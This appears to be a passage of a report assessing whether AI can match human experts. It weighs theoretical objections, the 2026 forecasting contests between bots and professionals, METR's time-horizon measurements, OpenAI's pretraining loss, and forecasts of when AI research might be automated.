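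Turing considered a similar objection. He agreed that no list of rules covers everything a person should do, because somebody will always meet a case that the list left out, such as a traffic light showing red and green together. But he distinguished rules that people consciously follow from laws that describe how they behave. Such laws can apply to a person who isn't following conscious rules, such as a cyclist keeping their balance.

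Polanyi's account of how tacit knowledge spreads also supports the no-ceiling argument. Apprentices learn by watching a master and trying for themselves, without anybody stating the knowledge, and a machine can learn in the same way. Another of Polanyi's examples of something people can do but not explain was recognising a face, and phones now recognise faces to unlock.

The remaining problem is practical. An apprentice sees, hears and touches things that no archive contains. That may be one reason Platformer's agent never learned to edit like Casey Newton.

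### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They are materialists, so they don't think the mind contains anything beyond physics. They claim that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that mathematics can't adequately model complex systems such as a human being in a changing environment.

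Their main argument is that such systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages over many cases, or over the past, can be a bad guide to how one case will go. They illustrate this with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The money grows by 5% a round on average, so if many people start with $100, their average after 100 rounds should be about $13,000, mostly because a few of them win enormous amounts. But a player who wins half of the rounds and loses half ends up with about 52 cents.

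A machine learning model's low error rate in training guarantees good results later only if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same range of situations with the same frequencies. Human life keeps producing situations that no dataset contains, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of it will ever be adequate.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything around them, which nobody could obtain. They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce one course of events without predicting any others.

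They are right that nobody will copy a brain particle by particle. But they also write that they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They therefore come close to granting that a machine with human skills is possible in principle, and the dispute becomes whether anyone can obtain one.

The weak point in this argument is the step from "nobody can model the whole system" to "no machine can do what it does". People have no mathematical model of the world either, and their experience is a small and biased sample of the past, yet a doctor can still cope with a new disease. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond well to such situations without any preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. If so, coping with a non-ergodic world doesn't require an adequate model of it, and they would need another reason why machines can't do it.

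AI may still learn a skill even if nothing guarantees that it will. Landgrebe and Smith predict that AI won't be able to cope with text sequences that are not in its training material. Six weeks after they published this, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was not in any model's training material. They are right, though, that AI has trouble when conditions change. GPT-5.5 did far worse in automated laboratories than in simulations of them.

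Finally, they argue that training data could never exist for the practical skill people use without thinking. That would be a serious obstacle for a system that learned only from records. But apprentices learn this kind of skill without such records, and a robot could produce its own data by practising, though much more slowly than AlphaGo Zero could by playing against itself.

### A proof that learning is intractable?

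*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most precise objection. It assumes that thinking is a form of computation, so it accepts that a machine could think in principle. But it claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough.

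They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, below some fixed length, that does slightly better than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, and A(s) is the program's response. B is the set of all possible responses, and B_s is the set of responses a person might give. If ten out of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, a program that guesses at random will be right 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. The learning method doesn't have to work every time.

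The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies a source of examples and promises that either a short, fast program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which is true, and it is known to be intractable.

Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true. Otherwise, the second would be. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the method can't exist.

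Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any source a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is much more orderly, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit this order to learn human behaviour well and still fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance.

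If the proof worked, it would also rule out things that computers already do. Nothing in it depends on human behaviour, so it would show that a computer can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof does show that no method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

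Turing gave an early example of a pattern that is simple to produce but very hard to learn. His small program answered any 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from earlier ones. Modern encryption relies on similar functions. People can't learn these functions from examples either, so a skill that people have learned through practice can't be that hard, at least for a learner with a brain like theirs.

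What a learner can learn depends partly on its starting assumptions. Guerzhoy points out that the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. A repaired proof would first need a mathematical definition of "human-like", and would then have to show that no design suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, so the question depends on evidence.

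That evidence mostly counts against van Rooij and colleagues, who hold that existing AI systems fail even the low standard they set for Dr. Ingenia. Yet language models predict the next word of unseen text far better than chance, and the next word is a piece of human behaviour. The standard is also the wrong one for expert work, because it measures how well a system imitates people. A chess program may win every game while playing unlike any person.

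In the later paper, Guerzhoy points out that a physical process on Earth produced people. If producing them is intractable, then either the usual mathematical assumptions about intractable problems are wrong or something almost impossibly unlikely happened here. This is a good argument that the task is not intractable in the mathematical sense. But evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and a process can be tractable in that sense and still need far too many resources.

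### Are people already near the limit?

A different objection is that the world itself limits how well anyone can do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but think this will happen in few real-world tasks. They argue that in many others, such as persuasion and forecasting, much of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the lowest error possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

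The mathematics of forecasting shows what such a limit looks like. A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and square it, so lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 70% expects a Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 80% expects 0.22, where lower is better. Nobody can expect to do better than 0.21, because the remaining error comes from chance. A machine can therefore improve very little on a team that is usually within ten points of the right probability.

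This limits how far a machine could get ahead of people, but it is no reason for a machine to stay behind them, since whatever makes 70% the right answer is as available to the machine as to anyone else. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the best machines and the best people should end up roughly level.

The limit also depends on what a forecaster knows. Someone with satellite images can forecast tomorrow's rain much more confidently than someone looking out of the window. People may forecast nearly as well as anyone could after reading 20 articles, but a machine that reads 20,000 and notices how they fit together could forecast more accurately.

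### The forecasting contests of 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI bots with professional forecasters on the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions.

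*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

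The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the right answer a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%. A score of −1.3 means about 1% lower.

The professionals' lead in both 2026 seasons was small enough that it could have been luck. In spring, when the teams had 99 questions in common, the data were consistent with anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

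Individual professionals were still ahead of individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. The bots reached parity partly by pooling their forecasts; the best bot in spring scored −4.5 on its own. Pooling helped only with good bots. A team of all 274 bots in summer scored −12.1.

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot named laertes led the summer contest with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second, and no AI had won the Cup before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that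 language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The bots' success depends heavily on their scaffolds. Preseen came third in the spring Cup. In the same contest, one of Metaculus's own bots, which runs a standard model with a simple prompt, came 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Less than a year earlier, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had contrasted the statistician Nate Silver's guess that this would take 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two.

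However, some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. The price is itself a forecast, so a system can do well by copying it. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. The Metaculus contests are therefore better evidence of the bots' own skill.

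### What parity implies about the limit

So far, these results agree with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* lists their claims about forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI wouldn't clearly outperform trained people, and the professional team on Metaculus still had a tiny lead. One win in an open contest doesn't change this much, since luck plays a large part in who comes first.

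But two teams can score the same while both are far from the limit. The bots' score rose by almost 19 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026 and by one point after that. This could be a limit or a pause, and two seasons are too few to tell. If people are close to the best possible forecasts, the bots' score should stay roughly where it is as the models improve. A large lead for the bots would show that people were further from the limit than they seemed.

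Prediction markets may give an earlier answer, because a bot that keeps making money there is beating the combined judgement of everyone who bets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), one start-up founder says that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. The blogger Scott Alexander believes this and similar claims. They suggest that human bettors' forecasts could be improved on, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to say so. A bot can also profit by reacting to news faster than people do, without making better forecasts than a person who had an hour to think.

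Even if people are close to the limit in forecasting, they may not be in other fields. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the broader view that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. Most expert work in science and engineering is also less exposed to chance than elections are. Whether a theorem has a proof, for example, doesn't depend on chance. Cooling a building over 25 years has a lowest possible cost, but nobody has shown that engineers usually get close to it.

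## How fast is the gap closing, and when might it close?

The gap is closing fast on clearly specified software tasks. The length of task that the best AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023, and it reached roughly a work week in 2026. Agents are also improving at work that needs judgement, but nobody has measured how quickly very precisely. Partly for this reason, forecasts of when AI could take over from expert AI researchers range from 2027 to the early 2030s.

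### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so a task that one person completes in an hour and another in four hours counts as two hours long.

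An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the agent succeeds with 50% probability. If an agent has a horizon of four hours and β is 1, it should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

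The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again would have fixed only some of the failures.

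### From three minutes to a work week

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228, including 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new set, the best time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old set. Counting only models since 2024, it had doubled every 89 days. In the original trend, which started in 2019, it doubled about every seven months.

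| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

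The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks the model couldn't do. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks for METR's November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

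METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong too.

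Some of the early growth in time horizons may also have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This can't explain the recent pace, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours about 18 months later, which is one doubling every three and a half months.

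### If the trend continues

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours. Reaching that from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven months at the recent rate. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings.

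| Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (recent) | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| 7 months (original trend) | November 2027 | December 2029 |

An error in the starting point would shift the dates less than an error in the growth rate. If Astra's true horizon were 17 hours, less than half the estimate, the dates in the first row would be about four months later. If growth returned to the original trend, the date for one-year tasks would be 19 months later.

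Agents may not need a one-year horizon to carry out a one-year project. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but teams routinely split a year's work into pieces of a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign work to the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

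### Clean tasks and other fields

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR says its human times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer than those of someone who already knows the project. A 40-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a week. Agents also did worse on METR's messier tasks, and worse again when people judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests.

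AI can be much further behind in other fields than in software. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons on tasks that involved looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

However, a large difference in time horizons can mean a fairly short delay. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, and if horizons double every 3.6 months, one that is 100 times shorter is two years behind. The more serious possibility is that some skills are improving more slowly, in which case the delay grows every year.

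METR's November update looks for such skills by including tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use, although METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to calculate a doubling time.

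### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers also measure progress by how well a model predicts text, before any reinforcement learning. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its pretraining loss is

loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

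OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that advances in AI mostly come from training better predictors, and that companies should use perplexity in shared safety standards.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and 17% a year after.

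This doesn't mean the models' skills are growing seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet over much the same period, the best time horizon went from a few minutes to several hours.

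The faster fall in loss also doesn't seem to have produced an equally clear change in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability, including Epoch's, don't show the same break in early 2026. On 5 December, METR offered a hypothesis to explain this, which is that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

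The acceleration might also be temporary. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years' worth of ordinary research at once. An OpenAI executive had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and it should fall more slowly once the company has caught up. A few more models would help settle this. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. The company admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

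Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But nobody has a formula for predicting from a model's loss how well it can design an experiment. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI has much better starting points for reinforcement learning than it had a year ago.

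### What forecasters are predicting

Forecasts of when AI will match experts differ by almost a century, partly because they are about different events.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
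| METR's simpler model | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

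*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of its kind, with answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be about the same, but the respondents put them 69 years apart. Their answers evidently depended a great deal on the wording. The survey also predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The estimate for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so a new survey might well give an earlier date again.

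The METR model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's, with only eight parameters. Its result, about 2032, appears in METR's *Notes* among the organisation's rough and unpolished work. The result dates from February, before most of the models the AI Futures Project considered in November.

The AI Futures Project now expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" sooner than it did in August (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. Now everyone in the group expects one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less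 than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 by extrapolating recent growth in research judgement, late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automation, and mid-2028 by extrapolating employees' own estimates of their uplift. They also kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and half of these reached a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027.

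Most of these methods rely on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's tentative guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and the mid-2028 date depends on self-reports, which tend to be too high. Lifland and colleagues could not confidently explain why the full model had been so wrong, so the few runs that matched may have done so for the wrong reasons. METR's report is a good reason to expect faster progress than before, but weak support for a particular year.

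OpenAI's March 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast. The company announced its "research intern" on schedule in September 2026, but it decides for itself what counts as success.

None of the forecasts about AI research covers when AI will match experts in other fields, where slow experiments and manufacturing may limit the pace of progress.

### The case for slower progress

Companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's tests do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that their agents complete with 80% success. Faisal reports results of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

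If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would amount to a delay of about 18 months at the recent growth rate in METR's data. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's success rates for its own agents on two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks (23% and 13% in March, 46% and 35% in October) provide a rough check. Drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

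| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR found, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the two groups, though October's agrees with Naam's. They suggest that agents have become better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% horizon matters more to an employer who wants to stop checking the work.

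The 80% figures may be misleading. Researchers may have given better agents harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Some real tasks are also impossible, for example because the necessary data don't exist, whereas METR removes faulty tasks from its tests. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's data also don't cover Anthropic, whose models might be further ahead.

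A second argument for a slowdown is that recent growth may have come from a source that will run out. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, which at first used a small share of their computing power. They could therefore use ten times as much computing power for it without spending much more overall. Once it takes up a large share, another tenfold increase requires close to ten times as many chips. If so, growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update doesn't show a slowdown yet.

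The third argument follows from Amdahl's law. As coding and calculation come to take almost no time, the pace of expert work will depend increasingly on judgement, computing power and slow experiments. This is the most convincing of the three arguments because it fits how agents failed on open-ended research and on Epoch's own tasks. But AI is also improving at work that has no automatic check. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished projects, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months.

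### How good past forecasts have been

People who extrapolated the original METR trend underestimated progress. The best time horizon was one hour in February 2025. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about six hours by September 2026, but METR measured roughly 40 hours.

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by then. METR's estimate at the time for GPT-5, released that month, was a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps.

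Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to correct such an error. In January, she predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. A few weeks later, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which had completed at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. By November, METR's figure was about a work week, which is near the top of her original range and less than half of her revised guess. METR's tasks changed during the year and it may not have tested the very best models, but so far her original forecast looks more accurate.

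AI has also passed some milestones years earlier than forecast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* revisits a forecast about the length of problems models can solve without writing out their reasoning. In spring 2026, the median forecast was that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes that September.

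These forecasts were all about test scores. It is harder to say who has been right about AI taking over whole research jobs, as the dispute over *AI 2027* shows. In this scenario, which members of the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI automates its own development in 2027. Using METR's guess about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the real speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Using data on how often agents finish the tasks that employees give them, Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of the tasks agents can reliably do by a factor of more than 100. Neither figure measures whether AI could run a research programme without people, the main event in the scenario.
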